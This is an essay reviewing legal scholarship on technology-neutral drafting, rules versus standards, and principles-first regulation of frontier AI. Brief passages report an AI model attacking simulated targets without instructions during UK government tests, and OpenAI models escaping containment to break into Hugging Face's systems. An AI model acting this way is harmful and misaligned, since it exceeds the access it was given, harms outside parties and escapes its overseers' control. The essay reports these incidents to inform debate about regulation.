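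Koops concludes that legislators should move away from specific technologies only as far as they can while still giving people enough certainty. How far that is depends on factors such as the law's purpose, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. He also suggests dividing rules between levels of law. For instance, a statute might require drone pilots to fly safely, while an agency sets the height limit and reviews it every few years. This seems sensible, and it lets a legislature combine a general principle with a detailed rule. The legislature still has to decide whether the statute should apply to drones, all aircraft or all dangerous conduct.

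### Where neutral drafting fails

Greenberg thinks technology neutrality often defeats itself. His evidence comes from American copyright law, which Congress has built around technology-neutral default rules since the 1970s. Congress has still revised the law many times, and the law has applied inconsistently to technologies that do essentially the same thing. Neutral drafting should have made the law durable and ensured equal treatment. Home video recorders and digital streaming both led to disputes that the drafters hadn't foreseen.

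He recommends a mixture of neutrality and specificity that he calls technological discrimination. Legislators would write laws for the technologies they know, staying neutral within each domain, and would leave courts and agencies to decide whether and how those laws apply to later inventions. A published reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of his analysis but attributes some of the errors to courts that didn't follow the neutral approach faithfully. Even if that is right, it only partly defends neutrality, because legislators have to write for existing courts, and a drafting method that depends on unusually consistent judges is riskier than it looks.

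Another legal scholar, Paul Ohm, argued in 2010 against technology-neutral surveillance laws. Surveillance is a special case because the statute gives powers to the state. If it lets police intercept "communications" by any means, they can adopt a tool that collects a thousand times as much as a telephone tap without a vote by legislators. If it covers only telephone taps, police must first ask legislators for the new power. So although an outdated law is a nuisance when it imposes a duty, it can protect people when it grants a power.

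Wording may also be less neutral than it appears. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that legislators who avoid naming a technology still tend to have one in mind, and that their assumptions show only when a different technology arrives. He tested this on the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, whose drafters worked from laws of the early 1970s. He found it more neutral than he had expected for its age, but on close reading he still found hidden assumptions about technology, and he concluded that pure neutrality is largely a myth.

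A law might, for example, require "the pilot" of any aircraft to keep it in sight. This names no particular technology and would cover a kite, a model aeroplane or a drone. But its drafters assumed that every aircraft has a pilot, and a drone that navigates by itself has none. The drone's owner could argue that the law doesn't apply to her, while an official could argue that it forbids such drones altogether.

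Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, explains why better drafting can't remove difficulties of this kind. In her account, the technologies that create legal problems are those that let people do new things. An electric can opener saves time but requires no new law. In vitro fertilisation produced something new, an embryo outside the body, and people had to decide what anyone may do with it.

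Bennett Moses distinguishes four legal problems that such changes cause: a new activity may need its own law, it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. Neutral drafting can reduce the gaps in coverage, but it helps little when an activity needs its own law. Nobody would have proposed a law for vehicles on fixed tracks before railways were possible, and an older neutral statute could hardly have settled who should pay when a train killed a farmer's cattle. She therefore thinks neutrality should be a goal for the whole legal system, including the courts, agencies and law reform bodies that can respond when something new appears. This is more realistic than expecting neutrality from a single statute, although it depends on those institutions having enough time, money and authority.

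### The case against technology-specific laws

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, accepts that drafters can't foresee the future but thinks this is a reason against writing new statutes. He would leave new technologies mainly to the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection, much of which judges have developed case by case. He thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

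He offers his history of the elevator as a warning. A 1905 legal treatise shows that courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevators. Legislatures still passed detailed statutes on matters such as rope strength and brake design. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules have aged badly, and the last one probably benefited the operators' union more than passengers. But showing that the general duty was enough would require knowing whether elevator deaths fell after the rules on ropes and brakes took effect.

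He gives three main examples from AI and digital commerce. The first is chatbots that defame people. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been to prison for bribery, and Meta's Llama model wrongly placed the activist Robby Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 2021. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, points out that existing American defamation law can apply to such cases because it depends on publishing a false statement with some degree of fault, whether or not a person composed it. In 1983 a Georgia court held that a telephone directory's misprint of a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" could be libel. On this reasoning, a developer is liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the developer learns about the statement and keeps publishing it.

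Self-driving cars are a harder case. Under existing law, the manufacturer is liable for an accident caused by a design defect, and a careless human driver is liable for negligence. But a car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a particular engineering decision. Dickinson admits that this strains the usual framework, and he lists several ways courts could respond. They could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. They could presume carelessness and let the manufacturer try to disprove it, which proved useful in litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, where the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the exact software bug. Or they could adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI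 systems that do the same task.

The remaining example is "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate customers, such as a countdown timer for a sale that never ends. Laws against fraud and deceptive trading already forbid the dishonest ones.

These examples make a good case that courts can handle many AI harms without a new statute, but they all involve identifiable people who suffer a loss and can then sue. They also show that the general law leaves much undecided. The options for self-driving cars would give quite different results in the same crash, and a manufacturer can't know which one a court will choose.

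Dickinson also argues that technology-specific statutes do harm. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the knowledge needed for good rules is scattered among millions of people and that no legislature can collect it. He notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, after at least a century of interest in the question, and concludes that legislators are unlikely to understand generative AI well enough to write wise laws about it. He adds that large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies take a long time to replace outdated rules.

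Some of these objections are about how detailed a law is, and others are about what it applies to. Slow revision is mainly a problem for detailed rules. A statute that only required people to fly drones safely would seldom need revising, even though it would be technology-specific, while a technology-neutral noise limit might need revising often. Lobbying for special treatment is more of a danger when a law singles out one industry, whether its wording is loose or precise.

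Dickinson's own case study, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, shows why the difference matters. Congress wrote the Act to stop hackers who broke into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. The Act makes it an offence to "exceed authorized access" to a computer, which might describe an employee who checks social media at work against company policy. Courts disagreed about the phrase for decades before the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Most of the trouble came from loose wording that left judges to decide what was forbidden. Dickinson treats the dispute as a failure of technology-specific lawmaking, and the Act does apply only to computers. But more detail would have helped, so the Act is an awkward example for Dickinson, who recommends broad standards over precise rules.

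Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, use the same economic theory of politics to raise a different worry, that mistakes in the law may go uncorrected. The people a new technology harms have to campaign for a change if the law permits it by default, while the people who profit from it have to campaign if the law restricts it. Whether anyone corrects a mistake depends on how numerous, organised and powerful each group is. The danger of lobbying doesn't by itself favour leaving the law alone, because a company powerful enough to shape a new statute to suit itself, as Dickinson fears, may also be powerful enough to prevent one that its scattered victims need.

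### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Legislators often can't write down exactly what they want, so they regulate something easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this substitute a proxy. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. It forbids some safe driving above 55 and permits some dangerous driving below it, but drivers and police find it much easier to apply than "drive safely". Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may be overinclusive (it covers harmless things), underinclusive (it misses harmful ones), or both.

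The most instructive case in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* is the control of American computer exports in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It couldn't easily measure how useful a computer would be to a weapons designer, so it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 MTOPS. According to the article, the controls at first succeeded in keeping supercomputers from America's adversaries.

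Ordinary computers then became faster, and the rule became overinclusive. Foreign companies were soon selling machines above the limit, so American manufacturers lost sales because of the controls, while buyers could still get the computers. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. In 2000 it raised the limit three more times, to 20,000, 28,000 and then 85,000, about 436 times the 1991 limit.

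In the late 1990s it also became practical to link many cheap computers into a cluster. Suppose the limit is 7,000 MTOPS and a buyer orders 20 machines of 500 MTOPS each. No machine needs a licence, but together they have a theoretical speed of 20 × 500 = 10,000 MTOPS. The rule was now underinclusive as well, and changing the limit could not fix this. Raising it would let buyers build clusters from even faster machines, and lowering it enough to cover the machines used in clusters would restrict the export of ordinary office computers. The MTOPS controls remained in force until 2006, and for nearly seven years they had no meaningful connection to their purpose.

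Nobody had drafted the original rule carelessly, and computer makers hadn't developed clusters to evade it. In other cases, people redesign a product because of the proxy. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. A year later the department banned those too, and waived the usual waiting period so that the new rule took effect in less than a week.

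A proxy can also fail when it defines what a rule applies to. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition. Congress made the opposite mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was too detailed and written for digital tape recorders that few people ever bought. Because the Act excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives, a court held that it didn't cover early MP3 players, which copied music from computers.

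One remedy is to avoid proxies. The main US antitrust statute declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal, and courts have worked with that wording for more than a century. But *The Governance Misspecification Problem* grants that "no vehicles in the park" is usually a better rule than "do not unreasonably annoy or endanger the safety of park visitors", because the broader wording is harder for visitors to follow and gives officials more discretion. Where a proxy is necessary, the article recommends stating the purpose in the rule so that courts can interpret the proxy accordingly. It also recommends reviewing and updating the rule frequently, though it concedes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

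The same difficulty affects rules for AI models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act also uses a computing-power threshold. Both use the amount of computing as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, but the proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. The cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy, for example, fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better algorithms let developers build models with the same dangerous abilities while staying below a fixed threshold, and cheaper computing lets more companies cross it with models that pose little danger. A regulator could avoid an outdated number by covering every model that "could seriously endanger the public". But a developer would then have to judge how dangerous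 its model might be before it knew whether the rule applied.

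## The case for general principles

People who favour general principles under uncertainty usually reason as follows:

1. To write a good detailed rule, lawmakers must know in advance which conduct is dangerous and which precautions work.
2. When a technology is new and nobody can give its risks defensible probabilities, lawmakers don't know this.
3. A principle lets them act anyway, because courts, agencies or firms can decide later what it requires.
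4. By then, whoever decides will know more.

The argument for general principles works only if people learn more about the risks before a court applies the principles, though this step often goes unstated. If nobody learns anything, a court that decides in ten years what "reasonable care" required of a drone maker will be guessing, just as the legislature would have been, and the drone maker will have spent those ten years without guidance.

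The first two steps of the argument hold better for some rules than for others. A lawmaker who can't estimate how often drones will hit people may still know that a slower drone does less damage, and so set a speed limit. The limit may be too strict or too lax, because choosing it well means weighing the injuries it prevents against the deliveries it delays. A duty to report every crash within 72 hours requires even less knowledge, because its purpose is to collect the missing records. The argument is most convincing against rules that prescribe a particular safety measure before anyone knows whether it works.

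### Paying now or paying later

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow treated the choice between rules and principles as a matter of timing and cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is decided before people act, and a standard, his word for a principle, as one whose content is decided afterwards. In the water pollution example from his encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a principle would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

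The list takes a lot of work to write, because somebody has to study the substances first, but a factory manager or a judge can then look them up. The principle is easy to write, but every manager who takes it seriously has to find out what is hazardous and predict what a court will think, and the court then has to investigate the hazards as well.

A simple formula captures the comparison. Suppose that a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a principle costs *S* to write and *s* each time. After *n* applications the rule has cost *R* + *rn* and the principle has cost *S* + *sn*. The rule is cheaper when

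*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per application, while a principle costs $2 million to write and $50,000 per application. In millions of dollars, the break-even point is (10 − 2) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 200 applications, below which the principle is cheaper.

A law is applied whenever somebody works out what it requires, so it can have thousands of applications and hardly any lawsuits. Kaplow mentions dry cleaning and automotive fluids, which many small businesses have to dispose of. It makes sense to study once how they should do this and tell them all. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study might never be worth the expense.

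Lawmakers who are uncertain about a risk may have to rewrite the rule. If they write it three times at full cost, the break-even point rises to (30 − 2) / 0.04 = 700 applications. How often the rule has to be rewritten then matters as much as how often it is applied. If ten companies each release four AI models a year, and a testing rule applies once to each release, the rule saves 40 × 0.04 = $1.6 million a year compared with a principle. If an agency has to rewrite it every two years, it saves $3.2 million between revisions that cost $10 million each, so it never recovers its cost. With the same costs, a disposal rule for 5,000 dry cleaners that each apply it once a year would save $200 million annually, enough to pay for a new version every month.

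To use the formula, lawmakers must forecast how often the law will apply and how soon it will need revising. They can sometimes estimate how often it will apply without knowing how likely the technology is to cause harm, for example by counting the companies that make it. Predicting how soon a rule will become outdated is harder. A lawmaker who chooses a principle because of uncertainty may therefore be relying on an estimate of the pace of change that is no better supported than the probabilities she rejected.

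The formula also leaves out the law's effect on conduct. Kaplow expects people to comply better with rules, because it costs them less to find out what rules require. If better compliance prevents $40,000 of harm per application, the break-even point in the example falls from 200 to 100. But a rule that lawmakers write too early may require the wrong precaution. If that causes $30,000 of extra harm per application, the break-even point rises from 200 to 800, and if it causes $40,000 or more, the rule is never worth writing. A lawmaker who doesn't know which precautions work can't tell which of these adjustments to make, so her uncertainty about the technology doesn't by itself favour the principle.

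People often prefer principles because they let courts consider all the circumstances of a case. Kaplow doubts that courts do this. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, neither side commissions a series of expert studies, and the judge doesn't spend months on the details. Tax codes and many safety regulations make finer distinctions than a jury would. And if a court does draw a subtle distinction, it affects only the conduct of people who could predict it.

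### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Courts can turn a principle into detailed rules as they decide cases. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described how this happened in accident law. Judges at first left a certain kind of accident to juries, who applied the general duty of care. Once the judges had seen enough cases to think they knew which precautions people should take, they began to direct juries accordingly, and their directions became rules.

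Kaplow questions whether the law should wait for courts to settle such questions. Until they do, people lack the guidance that a rule would have given them, and courts often decide with little more information than was available at the start. Each lawsuit provides only one data point, so a legislature that wants to know which solvents are poisonous will learn more, and sooner, by paying for a study. It can also revise a rule when better evidence arrives, as legislatures regularly do with tax codes. Kaplow sees no sign that the law changes more slowly in fields full of detailed rules than under the general duty of care.

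This reply is good when a study could answer the question. A laboratory can establish whether a solvent is poisonous, but not how millions of people will use a product that isn't on sale yet. Lawmakers have to wait to learn that, but they needn't wait for lawsuits. An agency that collects reports from every user will learn more than a court that hears only from those who sue.

Holmes expected the law to become steadily more detailed. Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal scholar of the next generation, expected judges to become more predictable by abandoning rigid categories and openly weighing the considerations on each side. In *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (1991), Johnston argues that neither forecast came true. Courts had replaced clear rules with balancing tests in many areas, but their decisions hadn't become much more predictable. Several states had passed statutes that protected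 company directors or city governments from liability under such tests.

Johnston offers an economic theory of why this happens. He accepts that even a clear rule is uncertain in borderline cases, but shows that such a rule still gives people different incentives from an open-ended balancing test. The form of the law therefore affects what people do and which disputes they take to court, and those disputes lead judges to change the law. His theory predicts "ceaseless oscillation" between rules and balancing tests. It concerns courts that decide accident cases, and an agency could deliberately follow a different path. But if Johnston is right, legislators shouldn't assume that courts will turn a principle into detailed rules.

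### What a regulator can learn from firms

A principle may also help a regulator discover what only firms know. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, illustrate this with banks. A bank that holds more capital can absorb larger losses, which makes the banking system safer. The regulator in their model knows what the extra safety is worth but not what the extra capital costs each bank, and she must set the same requirement for every bank.

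Suppose the extra capital is worth 10 to society for each bank that holds it, and costs some banks 6 and others 16. If the regulator writes a rule at the outset, she has to guess the share of low-cost banks, *q*. Requiring the capital brings a net gain of 4 from each low-cost bank and a net loss of 6 from each high-cost bank. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) > 0, that is, if *q* is above 60%.

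The regulator could instead require "due care" from the banks and decide later what that means. Each bank then chooses how much capital to hold without knowing what she will demand. By watching their choices, she can often infer how common low costs are among them and set a better requirement. But some banks will guess wrong, and will either hold more capital than they needed or have to raise more later at extra cost.

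The method can fail with one large bank. Suppose that the capital would bring a benefit of 10, and that raising it would cost the bank 6 now or 11 later. If the bank does nothing, the capital will no longer be worth requiring when the regulator decides, because the cost will exceed the benefit. The bank can foresee this, so it has a reason to wait. A rule at the outset would have the bank raise the capital at a cost of 6, for a gain of 4.

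Kotowski and colleagues conclude that principles become more attractive as the regulator's uncertainty grows, and less attractive when late changes are expensive or a few firms dominate the market. Frontier AI combines great uncertainty with a small number of very large developers, so the model doesn't clearly show which approach suits it better. The model also assumes a different kind of uncertainty, in which the regulator knows the benefit of the precaution and has probabilities for its cost. She can learn from a firm's behaviour what safety costs the firm, but not how likely a disaster is if the firm doesn't know either.

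### Principles first for frontier AI

The most detailed application of the argument to frontier AI is *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad duties, such as a duty on developers to reduce the risks from their systems "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent auditors would closely supervise how developers comply. Governments would urgently build their own expertise, and would probably replace many of the broad duties with more detailed rules as good practices emerged.

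The proposed supervision is intensive. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before making it available. Regulators would need the power to obtain information and correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. A legislature that passed the broad duty without funding this supervision would not be adopting the same proposal.

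Schuett and colleagues think some requirements should be more specific than others. For each of nine safety practices, they consider how specific the requirement should be in legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards. They think lawmakers can already specify which categories of information developers must report about their models. But they would keep requirements for screening training data abstract, because nobody yet understands all the ways data can make a model dangerous. They worry about too much detail even in voluntary standards.

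US regulation of nuclear power developed in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they moved towards principles, because the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and the industry found them too burdensome. An important difference, according to Schuett and colleagues, is that regulators at first knew more about nuclear technology than companies did, because the military had developed it. The example supports the view that detailed rules suit a regulator who is better informed than the industry, although the regulator's early expertise evidently wasn't enough to make the rules good.

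Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions. They accept that a more detailed approach might be better if any of these is doubtful.

| Assumption | What they infer from it |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly | The law should be adaptable and give regulators wide discretion |
| Many safety practices are still new | Prescribing a practice now may fail to make AI safe and may restrict good uses |
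| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Developers need freedom and a reason to look for better measures |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Regulators must supervise developers closely |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should bear the burden of finding adequate measures |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | A principle is more workable than a rule |
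| Developers can cope with unclear law | The uncertainty that a principle creates is tolerable |

### The seven assumptions in 2026

Developers still have difficulty saying how dangerous their models are. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. It is also becoming harder to measure what models can do. METR, which tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its results become unreliable for tasks that would take a skilled person more than 16 hours. If a statute had set a maximum score on such a test, regulators might now be unable to tell which models exceeded it. So the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that safety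 practices are new both look sound.

The claim that developers are best placed to improve safety practices is only partly convincing. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers pay well, can give researchers unrestricted access to models, and have invented widely used methods. They credit OpenAI, for example, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This is a good argument about methods that require changing a model from the inside, but it is weaker for testing and auditing, where outside groups such as METR have done much of the work and developers have an obvious interest in a favourable result.

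Developers' incentives also remain a problem. Schuett and colleagues suggested that a developer could comply with a principle by adopting a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and cited Anthropic's policy as an example. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). Other developers may not do the same, but the decision shows that a policy may be weakened after a regulator has accepted it as adequate. The regulator would need the power to object when that happens. Schuett and colleagues concede that bad incentives don't clearly favour either principles or rules, since a developer can interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

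The British government, at least, knows more than it did in 2024. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model before its release, with some of the company's safeguards switched off. In some runs, the model attacked simulated targets without any instructions about attacking them. The Institute doesn't regulate companies, but its work supports the assumption that officials can examine a developer's system without first writing a detailed rule for it. Tests can measure how often a model attacks the wrong target, but someone must still decide what rate is safe enough.

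The remaining assumption is that developers can cope with unclear law. The case for it in 2024 was that there were only a handful of frontier developers, all with very large resources. The best evidence since then suggests that the largest developers can do more than cope.

### Who prefers vague law

*Regulating emerging technologies*, a 2026 study, examined how the European Union drafted its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It compared participants' preferences and asked when and why they wanted the law to be more or less clear. Smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and more influential AI developers often preferred uncertainty.

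Economic theories of regulation can explain part of this. A large company can afford lawyers to argue about an unclear duty, and it may know facts that the regulator doesn't. But these theories assume that somebody has the relevant information. The study points out that the facts about an emerging technology may themselves be uncertain in the Knightian sense. It therefore proposes a further explanation, *asymmetric legal uncertainty*, in which everyone is equally ill-informed but some participants have a reputation for expertise. That reputation gives them some control over which account of the facts is accepted, and therefore over the legal consequences.

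Suppose a law requires "adequate" tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows which tests predict danger. Officials ask the leading developers how to test well, and the developers describe their own tests. Those tests become the standard for adequacy, although the developers had no better evidence than anyone else that they predict danger. These developers may reasonably expect later interpretations of the law to favor them. The study argues that unclear law lets companies speculate on favorable interpretations.

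This is a serious objection to leaving the content of a principle to the firms it governs. But the study's evidence concerns what participants wanted from one drafting process, and doesn't show that vague wording made anyone less safe. A developer might also favour a vague duty because, as Schuett and colleagues say, it leaves room for better safety measures. Detailed rules don't remove large companies' influence either, since lawmakers who lack information will consult the same experts when writing them. The advantage of a detailed rule is that outsiders can read and criticise it before it takes effect, whereas they may never find out what a regulator and a developer have privately agreed "adequate" means.

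Close supervision is the natural remedy, but it works only if supervisors can establish facts without relying on the developer. Enforcing a principle therefore requires more public expertise than one might expect from its short text.

### Too little notice

A further objection is that people bound by a principle can't be sure what it requires, and so may take too much care. Under the usual law of negligence, someone who falls slightly short of reasonable care may have to pay for all the resulting harm, while someone who does slightly more pays nothing. People who are unsure of the standard therefore have a reason to take more care than it requires. Kaplow mentions the suggestion that doctors practise overly defensive medicine for this reason, but adds that very great uncertainty may instead lead people to take too little care.

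The problem is worse when the harm could be catastrophic. If a court explains only after a disaster what reasonable care required, the explanation comes too late to protect the victims, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage.

A regulator can instead decide what a principle requires of a model before the model can harm the public, by making the developer submit a safety case before release. Kaplow notes that the distinction between giving the law its content early and giving it late may disappear for licences and other decisions about future conduct. Prior approval therefore answers much of the objection about notice. But a developer still doesn't know at the start of a project what the regulator will eventually accept, and may have spent years and a great deal of money on the model before finding out. The regulator also has to examine each model separately, which is feasible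 for forty releases a year but would not be for forty thousand.

### Who should decide how much danger to accept

A well-informed regulator or judge may still be the wrong person to decide what a principle means, because some disagreements are about values. In *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov compare courts with legislatures. They think that courts learn facts more cheaply, because the parties to a lawsuit pay for the evidence, and that legislatures are better at obtaining forecasts. Suppose a smoker with emphysema is suing a tobacco company for £50,000, and a £100,000 study would show how the law could save many lives. The smoker won't pay for the study and the judge can't commission it, but a parliament can.

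Kołacz and colleagues also argue that legislatures are better than judges at choosing between competing preferences, because voters elect legislators to do this and judges are usually reluctant to take sides. They conclude that judges should at first regulate "risky" technologies, where the main task is to compare costs with benefits, and that legislatures should regulate "uncertain" ones by statute. If nobody can calculate the costs and benefits, society has to decide how much uncertainty it will tolerate, which they consider a matter of preference.

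Their terms differ from the ones used here. Their main example of a risky technology is the self-driving car, which can injure people in familiar ways but whose accident rate was still unknown. That might count as Knightian uncertainty until records accumulate. Their example of an uncertain technology is 3D printing, which is closer to ignorance because nobody can predict all the ways people may use it. But their reasoning doesn't depend on the labels. If a regulator can name a catastrophe but can't say how likely it is, she can't determine from evidence alone how much society should give up to avoid it.

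Kołacz and colleagues' argument is about who should make the law, and a legislature can write a principle as easily as a detailed rule. However, a vague principle may leave the choice to the people they think should not make it. A statute that requires developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level" leaves a regulator or a judge to decide what is acceptable, which is the part of the question that depends most on values and least on technical knowledge.

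A legislature could avoid this by settling the value question itself and leaving the technical details open. For example, it could require developers of the most capable models to put safety ahead of speed of release whenever a mass-casualty attack is a realistic possibility, and let an agency decide which tests and safeguards are needed. The agency could change the tests as it learned more without deciding again how cautious society wants to be. But legislators would first have to agree on that level of caution, and if they disagree, they may find it easier to vote for a vague standard such as "acceptable" risk.

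## The case for application-specific rules and compensation

Bronwyn Howell, who teaches at the business school of Victoria University of Wellington, also starts from the fact that nobody knows what AI will do, but she wants lawmakers to regulate its uses one at a time. She made the case in two reports for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she objects to general safety rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) covers the harms that will happen anyway.

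She argues that regulators can manage a risk only if they know what might happen. Nobody can list everything that generative models might do, because the models and the societies that use them are complex and keep changing. A general duty to manage risk therefore can't prevent harms that nobody expects. In her view, lawmakers should write rules for particular uses, accept some harm while society learns, and compensate the victims through insurance.

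### What risk management presupposes

Howell's first premise uses "risk" in Knight's sense. In *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (AEI, 2024), she says that managing a harm requires defining it, detecting it, and designing a measure that prevents it reliably and for less than the harm would cost. This works for worn brakes because a mechanic knows why they cause crashes, can measure the pads, and can replace them cheaply. The developers of a language model often can't explain why it produced a particular output, and customers use it for purposes the developers never planned, so Howell thinks the developers can't even define all the harms.

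Howell (2024) complains that governments have overlooked uncertainty, where risks cannot be given probabilities. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, she counted 767 appearances of the word "risk" in the final text of the EU's AI Act, and found that the text mentions uncertainty only in discussing legal uncertainty.

But a law can deal with surprises without using the word. Drug companies must watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale because, as AEI acknowledges, nobody can anticipate all of them at approval. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until at least December 2027, include similar monitoring and a way to shut a system down after serious unexpected harm. A shutdown procedure can limit harm that nobody predicted. Howell's premise therefore holds for safeguards against one particular harm, but not for those that limit damage from any cause.

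### How many of the harms are surprises

Much of the debate about frontier AI is about harms that people have already named, though Howell is surely right that AI will also produce harms that nobody can list, which are cases of ignorance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, but OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time, so it had already thought of hacking as a possible harm. Writing a rule that required stronger containment during such tests would have taken no more foresight than that.

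Howell's conclusion that risk management can't prevent unknowable harms is close to true by definition, at least for targeted safeguards. But it leaves open how well those safeguards work against foreseeable harms. A general duty that prevented nine harms out of ten and missed only the surprising one would probably be worth having. To show that the duty is useless or harmful, Howell needs evidence that guarding against familiar dangers makes things worse, and she turns to the history of the car to provide it.

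### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, which limited the vehicle to walking pace. According to AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), the law lasted until 1896, and Vermont passed a similar one in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

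In Howell's telling, lawmakers knew that horses sometimes bolted and that runaway carriages hurt pedestrians, so they slowed the new vehicles down. The public lost the benefit of faster travel. The law guarded against loss of control, although an engine has no will and was less likely to bolt than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag instead of the vehicle, so they weren't ready for fast cars when the flags disappeared. AEI adds that many more people were harmed as a result, but gives no figures. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an earlier version of the story, describes the mistake as replacing an unfamiliar problem with a familiar one. Howell suspects that regulators are doing this again. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she says that they are watching for bias and deepfakes because earlier technology produced them.

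Her reading of the Act is a little unfair to the lawmakers who wrote it. The passage that AEI quotes also required the person with the flag to warn riders and help horses past the locomotive, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about engines frightening horses, a danger that really was new.

The bigger difficulty is that the red flag law was a detailed rule for one technology in one setting. Had Parliament only required drivers to take reasonable care, courts could have allowed higher speeds as soon as drivers showed that they could stop in time. The story is a good reason not to write detailed rules early, so if anything it supports general principles over application-specific rules.

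### Whether an application-specific rule needs less foresight

An application-specific rule needs less foresight in one respect. Hiring, for example, can go wrong in fewer ways than a general-purpose model can. Lawmakers also know a great deal about unfair hiring, and courts have heard discrimination cases for decades. Lawmakers don't need to understand how an AI hiring tool works to require an employer to check whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

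In another respect, application-specific regulation needs more foresight, because lawmakers must know which uses to write rules for. General-purpose models have no fixed list of uses. If people start treating a chatbot as a lawyer or a confidant before legislators anticipate it, the rules for hiring and medical devices won't help them. Some harms also occur outside any use. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was using them for recruitment or radiology, so rules for those uses would not have applied.

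Howell could answer that lawmakers should write each rule after the use it covers has caused trouble. That requires hardly any foresight, and it fits her advice in Pethokoukis and Howell to wait for more information and keep legal remedies ready in case of disaster. But this is an argument against all regulation in advance, including by specific rules. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, a rule for AI in medical diagnosis written before any hospital has tried it is also a guess.

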